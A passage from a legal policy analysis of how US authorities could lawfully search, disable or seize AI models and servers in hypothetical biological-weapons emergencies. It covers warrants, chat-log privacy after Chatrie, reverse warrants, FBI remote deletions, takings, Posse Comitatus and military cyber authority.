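In Case C, where a suspect runs an AI model on a rented server and has ordered DNA, investigators can usually lawfully search and disable the server within hours. They would find it much harder to search every customer's conversations to find an unknown suspect, or to delete a model from the computers of people who want to keep it.

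The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) explains that officials search when they intrude on a protected place or on privacy that society accepts as reasonable. They seize property when they meaningfully interfere with someone's possession of it. Switching off a server or deleting its model weights is therefore probably a seizure, even if done remotely.

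Officials normally need a warrant. A judge may issue one only if there is probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will find evidence of a crime. The warrant must also describe what officials may search and take, a requirement called particularity.

### The rented server

The suspect's messages and DNA order would probably give agents enough evidence for a warrant. They would serve it on the hosting company, which can often copy the server's disk and memory without alerting the suspect. Some conversations with a model may exist only in memory and disappear when the power goes off. Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which governs federal warrants, also lets agents take property that someone has used or intends to use in a crime. A judge could therefore allow agents to remove the suspect's copy of the model once they have saved the evidence.

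Working through the hosting company also protects its other customers. In 2011 FBI agents looking for one customer's servers at a Virginia data centre removed whole racks of equipment, which knocked unrelated websites offline.

Agents can act without a warrant in exigent circumstances, but they still need probable cause to search for evidence. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to search an arrested person's phone. It said they might not need one if, for example, the suspect is texting an accomplice who may be about to set off a bomb. A suspect sending an associate final instructions for releasing a virus would be similar.

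Agents may need only to take the server offline while they seek a warrant. In *Illinois v. McArthur* (2001), the Supreme Court let police keep a man from entering his home alone for about two hours while an officer got a warrant to search it for drugs. By the same reasoning, agents could have the hosting company disconnect the server from the internet and leave its contents untouched. They would then have to apply for the warrant promptly. In 2009, a federal appeals court threw out evidence from a hard drive because an agent had waited 21 days to apply.

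### Entering a building to save someone

Police may also enter a home without a warrant to help someone inside. In the Supreme Court's *Case v. Montana* (2026), William Case told his former girlfriend on the phone that he was going to kill himself. She heard a pop and then silence. Officers at the house saw an empty holster and what looked like a suicide note. They went in after about 40 minutes, and one of them shot Case when he came out of a closet holding what looked like a gun. He survived and was convicted of assaulting an officer.

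The justices unanimously held that officers need only an "objectively reasonable basis for believing" that an occupant is seriously injured or about to be. They rejected Case's argument that the officers had needed probable cause to believe he was in danger, because probable cause is a standard for criminal investigations and is poorly suited to rescues.

If agents saw the suspect through his window, lying on the floor beside his equipment, they could go in at once, but they could not use the rescue as an excuse to search his laptop. The Supreme Court said that officers may search only as far as reasonably necessary to deal with the emergency and stay safe. The ruling concerns danger to an occupant, so if agents feared that the suspect would release a virus across town, it would be legally safer to rely on exigent circumstances and show probable cause.

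### What an AI company may tell the FBI

The suspect may also have asked a hosted chatbot for advice. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars communications and cloud companies from giving the government what their customers write. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that the act covers both a user's prompts and the model's answers. She notes that courts have treated the data people exchange with websites as electronic communications for more than 20 years, even though only a computer is at the other end.

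Federal agents seem to agree. A Homeland Security agent cited the act when he applied for a warrant to serve on OpenAI, and the FBI used a warrant to get a suspect's conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Pfefferkorn cautions that the Homeland Security agent may simply have copied the wording from his usual form.

18 U.S.C. § 2702 lets a company disclose information without a warrant if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. The law once required "immediate" danger, but Congress removed that word in 2002. The change helps in a biological case, where the suspect may still have weeks of laboratory work ahead.

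| Information | May the company volunteer it in an emergency? | How officials can compel it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, connection times and internet addresses | Yes | Subpoena |
| Other account records | Yes | Court order based on specific facts, or a warrant |
| Past prompts and answers | Yes, if they relate to the emergency | Warrant |
| Future conversations, as they happen | This exception does not cover live monitoring | Wiretap order; in some emergencies, officials can start first and apply within 48 hours |

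Under § 2702, the company decides whether to disclose data, and the FBI cannot force it to. Employees also have good reason to check who is asking. In 2021, hackers posing as police reportedly tricked Apple and Meta into handing over customer data by sending forged emergency requests. The FBI and the main AI companies could avoid a dangerous delay by agreeing before a crisis on contacts and a way to verify them.

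If the company insists on a warrant, officials can still order it to preserve its existing records for 90 days, and they can extend that period once. The order doesn't need a judge's approval, so agents should send it in the first hour.

### Does the Constitution protect chat logs?

The Fourth Amendment may require a warrant even if the Stored Communications Act does not. For decades, the government could rely on the third-party doctrine, under which people lose their Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a business, such as a bank. The Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026) makes that doctrine a much weaker argument for obtaining chat logs without a warrant.

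In 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Virginia of $195,000. The police had no suspect, so they got a geofence warrant, which required Google to provide data about phones near the building around the time of the robbery. The search led them to Okello Chatrie. The government argued that it had not needed a warrant because the data covered only two hours and Chatrie had agreed to share his location with Google.

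The justices ruled 6–3 that getting the data was a search. Justice Kagan, writing for five of them, compared a person's location history to emails, documents and photographs, which people reasonably see as their own even when a company stores them. She wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, point out that *Chatrie* never mentions AI but undercuts the government's best argument for reading chat logs without a warrant. The law firm Perkins Coie calls the status of these logs an open question. The government has some support from Pennsylvania's highest court, which held that people who make ordinary Google searches cannot expect the records to stay private, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pennsylvania Allows Warrantless Use of Google Searches on Person*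 (2025). But that ruling came six months before *Chatrie*, and chatbot conversations can reveal much more than a search term, so courts will probably protect them.

If they do, the FBI may need exigent circumstances even when a company agrees to hand over a conversation under § 2702, because a statute cannot authorise an unconstitutional search. Evidence that the suspect was working on a dangerous virus and expected to receive DNA within days should be enough to show them. The Supreme Court noted that *Chatrie* does not cast doubt on warrantless geofence searches in a genuine emergency.

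### Could officials search everyone's prompts?

In Case A, investigators might know that someone used a jailbreak to get weapons help but not know who. They could seek an order for the company to search all its users' conversations. Lawyers call this kind of order a reverse warrant because investigators start with a clue and work back to a person. The Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* applies the term to geofence warrants and keyword warrants, which are used to identify people who searched for certain words.

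Federal authorities have already obtained a warrant to identify a chatbot user. In 2025, an undercover investigator in a child-exploitation case was talking online to a suspect known only by a username. The suspect said he had asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from *Star Trek*, and shared the answer. Prosecutors got a warrant requiring OpenAI to identify the user who had made that request on about April 18.

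That warrant was easy to defend because it described one person's unusual conversation. Stanford CIS (2025), a research centre at Stanford Law School, asks whether prosecutors will look for a friendly judge to approve a broader warrant. It also asks how far back OpenAI can search for a particular prompt.

A warrant for every conversation about viruses would almost certainly fail, because it would expose students, doctors and worried patients, most of whom officials would have no good reason to suspect. Some judges would reject narrower warrants too. According to the Congressional Research Service, a federal appeals court in the South held in 2024 that a geofence warrant was a general warrant, the kind of open-ended search order the Fourth Amendment was written to forbid. The court objected partly because Google had to search its whole database to find the relevant users. An AI company would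 have to do the same for even a narrow request.

Courts are more likely to accept a warrant limited to conversations from a few specified days that contain both the exact text of the jailbreak and a request about a particular pathogen. Some courts may still find this too broad. Fine Day Radio's *Courts Debate Privacy as Police Use Google Searches to Catch Criminals* describes a Colorado case in which police investigating a fatal arson asked Google who had searched for the address during the previous 15 days. Google found 61 searches from eight accounts, which helped police identify three teenage suspects. Colorado's highest court ruled that the warrant was flawed because police lacked probable cause for each individual, but it let prosecutors use the evidence.

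A narrow search would also find innocent people. In the Pennsylvania case, many of the 57 matching searches came from emergency workers looking for the victim's house. In Case A, the company would probably find safety researchers and journalists testing the jailbreak.

Officials can reduce these problems by returning to the judge before they learn anyone's name. In *Chatrie*, Google gave the police anonymous data about 19 users, then more data about nine of them, and finally three names. The police chose whom to investigate further at each stage. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, thought the later stages violated the Fourth Amendment because no judge had approved those choices. She noted that officers first wanted everything about all 19 users and narrowed their request only because Google insisted. The majority left the warrant's validity to a lower court.

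In a biological case, the company could first report how many conversations matched and give agents the relevant passages without names. The agents could then explain to the judge which passages suggested a real weapons project. This might add only an hour or two if the judge is on the telephone.

If an attack seemed imminent, the government could also cite *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000). The Supreme Court struck down roadblocks police had set up to look for drugs, but said the Constitution would almost certainly allow a suitably designed roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack. An automated search that showed agents only the matching conversations might qualify by analogy. But nobody has tested the argument on private messages, and a short stop at a roadblock reveals much less than a chat log.

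Relying on the monitoring that AI companies already do would be simpler. The Fourth Amendment does not restrict a company that scans conversations for its own reasons, so the company can report a dangerous user under § 2702. But if the FBI tells the company what to scan for, a court may treat the company as the government's agent and apply the amendment.

A company can also make such searches impossible. In July 2025 Google moved location histories onto users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. Pfefferkorn thinks AI companies should learn from this and resist overbroad requests. That would protect users' privacy, but a company that kept no logs could not help investigators find an attacker.

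### Changing computers from a distance

The FBI has often altered private computers over the internet, though its authority to do so was unclear until 2016. In 2015, it secretly ran a child-abuse website called Playpen and sent visitors code that revealed their internet addresses. A single warrant from a magistrate judge in Virginia covered thousands of computers around the world, but several courts ruled that she could not authorise searches outside her district.

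Rule 41 now lets one judge approve remote searches outside the judge's district if someone has used technology to hide a computer's location, or if agents are investigating certain computer-damage crimes and the damaged machines are in five or more federal districts. Agents must make reasonable efforts to give the owner a copy of the warrant.

The government's first major operation of this kind came before the change and targeted Coreflood, a program that stole banking passwords from hundreds of thousands of infected computers. In 2011 the Justice Department sued Coreflood's unknown operators and obtained a temporary restraining order. The order let a non-profit replace the criminals' control servers with its own, which sent Coreflood a command to stop running. Coreflood started again whenever someone restarted an infected computer, so the replacement servers had to keep repeating the command.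 The FBI later deleted the program from some computers, but only with the owners' written consent.

Later orders let agents delete files without asking the owners first. In 2021 hackers broke into Microsoft Exchange email servers and installed web shells, small programs that gave them continued access. The FBI deleted the web shells by sending commands to the servers through them. It has since removed Chinese and Russian malware from routers in homes and small offices.

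| Operation | What the court allowed | Limits | How owners found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreflood, 2011 | Take over the control servers and tell the malware to stop | No access to files on infected computers | Internet providers told customers, who could opt out |
| Exchange servers, 2021 | Copy the web shells as evidence and delete them | No repairs to the security flaw and no removal of other malware | The FBI emailed owners afterwards or asked their providers to tell them |
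| Routers in a Chinese hacking network, 2023–24 | Delete malware and temporarily block reinfection | No interference with normal use; restarting the router removed the block | The FBI or internet providers contacted owners |
| Routers in a Russian hacking network, 2024 | Copy and delete malicious files, and change settings to keep the hackers out | Owners could reverse the changes | The FBI or internet providers contacted owners |

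These operations are weak precedents for deleting an open-weight model in Case B. The owners of the infected computers had not chosen to install the malware, and almost all would have wanted the FBI to remove it. Someone who has downloaded a model usually wants to keep it and may be using it for research or business. Deleting it would also raise free-speech objections.

Rule 41 would not fit either. Officials could not use its provision on computer-damage crimes to cover thousands of machines, because people who download a published model have not damaged anyone's computer. Its provision on hidden locations could help with a suspect who concealed his server, but agents would still need probable cause to search it. Gaining access would also be harder than it was when the FBI removed the web shells through an entrance the hackers had already made. Agents would have to break into an ordinary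 owner's computer and might damage it.

The precedents would support the FBI much more strongly if an attacker were running the model on computers he had hacked. Their owners would not want it there, and the FBI could argue, as it did in 2021, that it was cleaning up after a break-in.

### When can a hearing wait?

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking property without due process of law. Due process usually requires giving the owner notice and a hearing beforehand, but courts allow officials to act first in an emergency.

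The classic case on seizing property without a prior hearing is *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908). City inspectors decided that 47 barrels of poultry in a warehouse had gone bad and ordered the company to hand them over for destruction. The company refused, and the city stopped deliveries to and from the warehouse. The company argued that it should have had a hearing first. The Supreme Court disagreed, because people might eat the poultry before a hearing could settle the matter. The owner could sue afterwards, and would win damages if the poultry had been fit to eat.

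A dangerous model is in some ways a stronger case than rotten meat for acting before a hearing, since a user can copy dangerous instructions in seconds. In *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993), the Supreme Court required a hearing before the government seized a house over a drug crime, partly because nobody can move or hide a house, whereas model weights are easy to move and hide. But inspectors can recognise rotten meat fairly reliably, while experts may disagree about whether a chatbot's answer would help an attacker. The company should have a hearing sooner when the risk of a mistake is greater.

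Damages suits, the protection that the Court relied on in 1908, have also become weaker because officials now have broad immunity from them, so a prompt hearing matters more. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors shut down a dangerous mine immediately. The owner could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. A similar deadline would suit an AI company, although a shutdown affecting millions of users would justify a shorter one.

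Mark and Scher consider due-process concerns negligible if developers must get approval before releasing a model, but they want the law to define what developers are entitled to and when that entitlement begins. An emergency order is harder to defend because it interrupts a service the company already provides.

Officials can greatly reduce the harm from a mistake by stopping the model without destroying it. A court can keep a sealed copy of the weights indefinitely and return it if the government turns out to be wrong, whereas Chicago could not keep the poultry fresh until a trial.

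### Would the government have to pay?

The Fifth Amendment also requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use, but courts have long made an exception for public necessity. During a fire in San Francisco in 1849, the city's chief official, John Geary, ordered Pascal Surocco's house blown up to stop the flames from spreading. Surocco sued for the goods he had been unable to save, and California's highest court ruled against him in *Surocco v. Geary* (1853). Justice Gorsuch cited the decision in his separate opinion in *Case v. Montana* as part of a long tradition in which property rights give way to human safety. The ruling on the oil terminals destroyed in Manila in 1941 belongs to the same tradition.

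The Supreme Court refused to apply the exception in *Mitchell v. Harmony* (1852) because the danger had not been immediate. An army officer had seized a trader's wagons and goods during the Mexican–American War, partly to keep them from the enemy, and the Court made him pay for the lost property. Modern courts disagree about how broadly the exception applies. In 2020, police in Texas badly damaged Vicki Baker's house while pursuing an armed kidnapper. A federal appeals court held that the Constitution did not require compensation because the police had needed to act to prevent imminent harm. The Supreme Court declined to hear her case in 2024, but Justices Sotomayor and Gorsuch called the issue important and unresolved.

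The suspect in Case C would have almost no claim to compensation for his copy of the model, because he was using it to commit a crime. An innocent company whose model had to go offline for a few days would probably get none either. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Judges weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. A long shutdown could still support a serious claim, especially if the danger had passed.

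The company's claim for compensation would be strongest if officials took or destroyed its only copy of the weights. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers when it took part of their crop, and that this rule covers movable property as well as land. A court would probably treat digital weights much the same way if the owner had lost them completely. The government could still argue necessity, but it would have to explain why a sealed copy was too dangerous to keep.

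The government might also have to pay compensation for an unlawful order. Landlords sued for compensation over the CDC's eviction ban in July 2021, and the Supreme Court blocked the ban a month later. In 2024 a federal appeals court let the landlords' claim go ahead even though the CDC had exceeded its powers. An AI company could make a similar argument after an improper takedown. Its claim would not delay the order, because owners normally seek compensation afterwards, but taxpayers could owe a very large sum for a model that took years and a lot of money to build.

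## May the military or intelligence agencies operate against servers inside the United States?

The armed forces and the intelligence agencies generally may not search or disable a private server inside the United States on their own authority. In Case C, the FBI would have to lead, and the military could help mainly with the pathogen. The military has more freedom to act against a foreign attacker's computers abroad, though those operations can also affect Americans.

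Someone would probably suggest using the military in a crisis, because many of the government's most skilled hackers work for the Defense Department's Cyber Command and for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. A cyber operation uses a computer network to enter, disrupt or damage a system. An information operation alters, disrupts or plants information to affect an opponent's systems or decisions. These labels are loose, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) notes that the government has no official definition of the related term "information warfare". Lawyers therefore need to know what a proposed operation would do and whom it would affect.

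| Proposal | Aim | Legal effect | Most plausible lawful route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt a host | Cut off the suspect's model | Interferes with the host's property and perhaps its other customers | FBI, with a warrant or in exigent circumstances |
| Corrupt or replace files | Make the suspect's copy useless | Seizes his property and changes evidence | FBI, with a warrant that allows it |
| Plant decoys | Waste an attacker's time | May deceive innocent people too | FBI against one suspect; no clear route on a public website |
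| Deceive a suspect | Learn his plans or delay him | Usually lawful, but can invalidate his consent to a search | FBI |
| Counter false public claims | Prevent panic and bad medical decisions | Lawful if open; may be illegal propaganda if the government hides its role | Health officials |

### The Posse Comitatus Act

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to "execute the laws" unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it. 10 U.S.C. § 275 also requires the defense secretary to issue rules that keep troops from directly taking part in searches, seizures and arrests unless another law authorizes it.

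These limits also apply to computer searches. In 2010, a Naval Criminal Investigative Service agent in Georgia scanned computers throughout Washington state for people sharing child-abuse images. The scan led him to a civilian, Michael Dreyer, whose home local police later searched. In *United States v. Dreyer* (2015), a federal appeals court held that the scan broke the rules against military enforcement of civilian law because it covered the whole state and wasn't limited to people connected with the military. The court still let prosecutors use the evidence.

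If Cyber Command searched the rented server in Case C to help prosecutors, it would have much the same problem. The government could argue that it was defending the country, and courts allow the military to act for a genuine military purpose even when this also helps the police. That argument would be plausible if a foreign army were behind the plot, but it is weak when the FBI can arrest the suspect and the hosting company can switch off the server.

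The Posse Comitatus Act doesn't stop the military from lending equipment, giving expert advice or passing on information it comes across in its normal work. It also doesn't cover National Guard troops under a governor's command, so a state could send its Guard's computer specialists to help the FBI. They could still search a server only with a warrant, with consent or in an emergency.

### The National Guard rulings of 2025 and 2026

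The president can't avoid the act simply by taking control of the Guard. In June 2025, President Trump called 4,000 members of California's National Guard into federal service during protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids. He relied on 10 U.S.C. § 12406, which lets a president do this when he cannot execute the laws with "the regular forces", or when there is a rebellion or a danger of one. He later tried to use the same statute in Illinois.

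In December 2025, the Supreme Court refused to let the Illinois deployment go ahead while the case continued. It read "regular forces" as probably meaning the US military, so the president would need a situation in which the military could lawfully execute the laws. WKNO's *Supreme Court rules against Trump in National Guard case* (2025) quotes the majority's conclusion that the government had "failed to identify a source of authority" for using the military that way in Illinois. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, thought the president's inherent power to protect federal officers and property might be enough. Even under that view, the military would have little authority to act against a private server that nobody was using to threaten federal officers or property.

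The Illinois ruling was only preliminary, but the federal appeals court for the western states followed it in October 2026, holding by two votes to one that the California deployment was unlawful. According to *9th Circuit Deals Trump Major National Guard Defeat* (2026), from the conservative website RedState, the majority found that the government had not shown that it could legally use regular troops for law enforcement, and that sporadic violence during protests was not an organised uprising. The dissenting judge thought the court should have let the administration drop its appeal. Fox 11's *Trump's National Guard deployment to LA was unlawful, court rules* reports that the same court had let the deployment continue earlier in the case, but even then rejected the argument that judges may not review such a decision.

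The October ruling binds later panels of the same court, according to UA.News' *US court rules Trump’s California National Guard deployment unlawful*. That court covers California and Washington state, where many of the largest AI and cloud companies have their headquarters. If the president took control of a state's National Guard hackers to disable a server there, a judge would probably ask for evidence of the emergency and for a law that allowed troops to do this.

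### The exception for biological weapons

Congress has written such a law for biological emergencies. Section 175a of title 18, the U.S. Code's *Requests for military assistance to enforce prohibition in certain emergencies* (2022), lets the attorney general ask the defense secretary for help in enforcing § 175, the main criminal ban on biological weapons. Section 175a still cites its companion statute as § 382 of title 10, which Congress renumbered as § 282 in 2016, but a court would be unlikely to treat the outdated citation as a serious obstacle.

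Section 282 of the U.S. Code sets the conditions. The attorney general must request the help, and both officials must agree that there is an emergency involving a weapon of mass destruction. The defense secretary must also find that helping won't harm military preparedness. An emergency counts only if it seriously threatens US interests and meets three further tests:

- civilian experts and equipment are not readily available to counter the immediate threat from the weapon;
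- the military's special abilities are necessary and critical;
- enforcement of the weapons laws would be seriously impaired without military help.

The two officials could make these findings within hours, and their deputies can normally act for them. Troops could then operate equipment to monitor, contain, disable or dispose of the weapon or its "elements". If the FBI found a leaking culture in the suspect's laboratory and had no team able to make it safe, military specialists could do so.

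Section 282 is much harder to apply to the server. It is about countering a weapon, and its examples of help are things people do to a physical hazard. The government might argue that the model is an element of the weapon because the suspect needs its advice, but a court would probably see the model as closer to a textbook or an adviser. The government would also struggle to pass the first test, because an employee of the hosting company can disconnect the server faster than Cyber Command can break into it.

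The regulations under § 282 normally may not allow troops to make arrests, take a direct part in searches for evidence, or collect intelligence for law enforcement. They may allow these activities if immediate action is necessary to protect human life, civilian officers cannot take it, and the action is otherwise lawful. The case for a military cyber operation inside the country is strongest when the server controls equipment that is about to release a virus and only a military team can stop it in time, because disabling the server would also disable the weapon.

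### Would the Insurrection Act help?

The Insurrection Act, a group of laws dating to 1792, is the broadest exception to the Posse Comitatus Act. It lets the president use troops when a state asks for help against an insurrection. The president can also act without a request when rebellion or unlawful obstruction makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts, or when certain kinds of violence or conspiracy obstruct the law. In either case, the president must first order the insurgents to disperse by proclamation. President George H. W. Bush used the act during the 1992 Los Angeles riots, at the governor's request.

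Homeland Security Newswire's *Presidential Discretion and the Insurrection Act* argues that the Illinois ruling makes presidents more likely to invoke the Insurrection Act, because § 12406 has become nearly useless for law enforcement. The act's wording is dangerously broad. A "conspiracy" that "opposes or obstructs" federal law could, if read literally, include almost any organised crime, including a small group making a pathogen.

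But the suspect in Case C is not stopping judges from issuing warrants or the FBI from carrying them out. The act would make more sense if an armed group controlled a laboratory and had driven off the police. Courts have traditionally given presidents broad discretion to decide when an insurrection exists, so a judge might not immediately block an order to send troops. Even then, the troops would have to obey the Fourth Amendment.

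### How far does military cyber authority reach?

Section 394 of title 10 (*Authorities concerning military cyber operations*) looks more promising for the government. It directs the defense secretary to conduct cyber operations to defend the United States, "including in response to malicious cyber activity" by a foreign power. It contains no geographic limit, and the word "including" suggests that it covers other threats too.

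However, § 394 applies only when somebody has "appropriately authorized" an operation, and it does not itself authorize any particular one, so it doesn't look like the express permission that the Posse Comitatus Act requires. Two laws describing operations that a president could approve also specifically allow action in "foreign cyberspace". The first, from 2018, covers campaigns of cyberattacks by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran, and the second, from 2022, covers foreign attacks against the government or critical infrastructure. Lawfare describes the 2018 law as advance permission for some responses.

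Neither law fits Case C well, even if the suspect works for one of those governments. Both laws concern attacks in cyberspace, and someone who asks an AI model about a virus is not attacking a computer. The president could still order a military operation abroad under his constitutional powers.

Computer-crime law creates another difference between domestic and foreign operations. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids entering or damaging many computers without permission. It exempts lawfully authorised work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but does not mention the military. Ney (2020), then the Defense Department's general counsel, argued in *Some Considerations for Conducting Legal Reviews of U.S. Military Cyber Operations* that it would be unreasonable to read the act as restricting authorised military operations "abroad against foreign actors". His reasoning is sensible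 for a hostile government's server, but he did not extend it to an American company's machines.

Military commanders can prepare quickly for operations abroad. Ney describes a 2018 presidential memorandum that lets the president delegate defined powers to the defense secretary for urgent cyber operations. Under § 395, the secretary must notify the congressional defense committees within 48 hours after a sensitive operation. Notifying Congress afterwards could not authorize an operation that the military lacked authority to begin.

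### Intelligence agencies and covert action

Having the CIA or the NSA carry out an operation does not make it lawful. The National Security Act of 1947 denies the CIA police powers and "internal security functions". The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* defines covert action as activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the American role. Shutting off one suspect's server in Virginia does not fit this definition well.

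Under 50 U.S.C. § 3093, the president must approve a covert action in a written finding, which may not authorise anything that breaks the Constitution or a federal statute. If there is no time to write the finding first, officials must write it within 48 hours of the president's decision. The statute also forbids any covert action intended to influence "United States political processes, public opinion, policies, or media", so the CIA could not secretly place stories in American newspapers to make people distrust an AI company, however dangerous its model was.

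The military has a separate route because Congress treats clandestine military operations in cyberspace as "traditional military activity", which is outside the covert-action rules. *A New Framework for Cyber Operations* (Watford, 2024) argues that the usual distinction between this activity and intelligence collection is outdated because the two are hard to tell apart on a network. Officials might choose whichever label brings lighter oversight. This matters less inside the United States, where neither label exempts an operation from the Posse Comitatus Act or the Fourth Amendment.

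Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, sets out each intelligence agency's role. It generally bars the CIA from electronic surveillance inside the country and leaves most secret physical searches there to the FBI. It also lets intelligence agencies lend federal investigators equipment and experts. An NSA specialist could therefore help the FBI understand an unusual file system while FBI agents carried out the warrant. A president can change the order without Congress, but not the statutes or the Constitution.

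### Deceiving a suspect

Police may lie to suspects in many situations. In *Frazier v. Cupp* (1969), officers falsely told a murder suspect that his cousin had confessed, and the Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to use the confession that followed. Undercover agents may also pretend to be accomplices or suppliers. In Case C, an FBI agent could pose as a DNA seller and delay the order, as long as the FBI did not persuade an otherwise unwilling person to commit the crime.

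Deception is riskier when agents use it to avoid getting a warrant. In 2014, FBI agents investigating illegal gambling had internet service cut off to several villas at a Las Vegas hotel, then entered disguised as repairmen. A federal judge threw out the evidence because the guests had not freely consented to a search. Agents in Case C could similarly lose evidence if they disrupted the server and tricked the suspect into letting them repair it. With a warrant, they would not need his consent.

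A lie to one person can also affect others. In 2007, an FBI agent posed as an Associated Press editor and sent a fake article to a teenager suspected of making bomb threats. News organisations objected that such deception makes people less willing to trust real reporters. The Justice Department's inspector general found that the impersonation broke no policy then in force, but the FBI has since required senior approval before an agent impersonates a journalist.

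Replacing files on the suspect's server is also dangerous in practice, because the altered instructions might lead him to make something nobody had planned for rather than something harmless. Agents would do better to copy the evidence and remove his access.

### Deceiving the public

The government may openly tell the public that a claim is false. If a video says that the FBI has found a virus in a city's tap water, health officials can publish their test results and ask broadcasters to report them. The First Amendment does not require the government to stay neutral about facts, but it does prevent officials from threatening a website that refuses to remove the video.

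Annual spending laws forbid covert government propaganda. In 2004, congressional auditors concluded that the health department's videos about Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, broke this rule. The department had sent the videos to television stations. They looked like ordinary news reports, and viewers had no way to know that the government had made them.

The military has a stricter rule. Under § 398(c) of the U.S. Code, the Defense Department may not spend money on a clandestine "military information support operation" (an effort to change what an audience thinks or does) if it is designed to influence Americans' opinions, politics or policies, or the media that American organisations produce for them. The U.S. Code's *Principal Information Operations Advisor* also requires a senior official to manage the risk that Americans will see messages meant only for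 foreigners. If the government put a message on a popular American website, it could hardly argue that Americans had read it by accident.

Fake copies of a model's weights, which somebody might propose in Case B, are less clearly covered. They are meant to waste an attacker's time, so the military could argue that they do not influence anyone's opinions. But thousands of researchers and companies might also download them. A faulty copy could give false medical or laboratory information to users who trusted it, and damage to their computers or work could lead to lawsuits. No statute clearly authorises any agency to post fake weights on a public website. The benefit would also be small if the developer had published a hash that let careful users recognise the genuine file.

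The propaganda rules also have a gap. If the health secretary falsely announced that a virus was harmless so that the suspect would come out of hiding, this would probably not be covert propaganda, because everyone would know who was speaking. No general law makes it a crime for officials to mislead the public. The announcement would still be a serious mistake, because exposed people might not seek treatment and fewer people would believe the next warning. Officials can keep an investigation secret without lying about the danger.

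### When operations abroad affect Americans

If the suspect's associates ran the same model on a server overseas, Cyber Command could operate against that server with the president's authority, but military lawyers would also have to consider any Americans who use it. Ney gives the example of a foreign government that spreads election messages online while pretending to be American. He concludes that the military can sometimes disrupt this, although Americans have a First Amendment right to receive information from abroad. The factors he considers include whether the operation targets the foreign actor rather than the message, how far it can ignore the message's content, and where the target is.

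Those factors favour an operation against a foreign weapons team's private server. They give less support to an attack on a foreign website that offers the weights to everyone, including American scientists, because officials would be trying to stop people from getting that particular file.

A later Department of Defense general counsel, Caroline Krass, discussed the Fourth Amendment in a 2023 speech to Cyber Command's lawyers, published as *DOD General Counsel Remarks at U.S. Cyber Command Legal Conference*. She explained that the amendment protects Americans everywhere and generally protects other people inside the United States, but usually does not protect foreigners abroad. If an operation against a foreign target also picks up an American's messages, the government generally does not need a warrant, but the search must still be reasonable. To assess this, lawyers consider how narrowly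 the operation collects information and what limits apply to keeping, sharing and searching it afterwards.

Krass expressly limited this part of her speech to systems outside the United States. She also acknowledged that courts often do not review such operations, which leaves government lawyers as the main check. Both general counsels were describing their own department's position, so a judge could disagree.

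### An American server with a foreign or unknown user

Davis and Biller (2022), in *Air Force Cyber Law Primer*, recommend that lawyers consider the physical equipment, the network and the user's online identity separately, since each may point to a different country. For example, a server in Virginia may have a customer in Berlin who uses a false name and routes his traffic through a third country.

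A user who is a foreigner abroad probably has little or no Fourth Amendment protection of his own. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the amendment did not apply when American agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. But those homes were outside the country, so the case did not decide whether the amendment protects a foreigner's data on an American server. The hosting company has constitutional rights in its own equipment, and other customers may have files on the same machine. The Posse Comitatus Act also still applies to an operation inside the United States when the target is a foreigner.

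Intelligence law also lets the government read foreigners' messages in some cases. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the FBI can ask a special court to approve surveillance of an agent of a foreign power. In an emergency, the attorney general can approve it first and apply to the court within seven days. Section 702 of the act lets the government require American companies to help it collect the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual warrant. Congress had set section 702 to expire in April 2026, so officials would need to check whether it was still in force. None of these powers allows agencies to destroy a server or alter its files.

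When nobody knows who the user is, the safest course is to assume that he is an American. Investigators can get a warrant for the server without knowing his name, and the warrant is still useful if he turns out to be a foreigner. If the military acts first on a guess that he is foreign, and he is actually a student in Ohio, the government cannot easily undo the mistake.

### Which agency should lead in Case C?

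The FBI should lead, under the attorney general. It investigates biological-weapons crimes and can get warrants, and the computer-crime law exempts its authorised work. It can also ask the hosting company to preserve and disconnect the server, which is usually safer than hacking into it.

The NSA and CIA could send the FBI anything they learned about the suspect's contacts overseas. If a foreign government or group were behind the plot, the president could order Cyber Command to act against its computers abroad while the FBI dealt with the server in the United States. The FBI and Cyber Command would need to coordinate their timing, because an attack on the foreign computers might warn the suspect before agents had copied his files.

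The attorney general and defense secretary should prepare a § 282 request as soon as investigators suspect a live pathogen. They could approve it if civilian teams could not handle the material. The request should name the culture and equipment that troops may touch and leave the server to the FBI, unless the server is about to release the weapon.

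## How can emergency powers be written in advance?

Officials can draft a § 282 request for military help, or almost any other emergency document, long before they have a suspect, but drafting doesn't give them new powers. In Case A, where a jailbroken hosted model gives weapons help to anyone who asks, no statute clearly lets them order an American company to stop answering Americans. Only Congress can pass one, and the power would have to work within hours but be too narrow for a president to use for other purposes.

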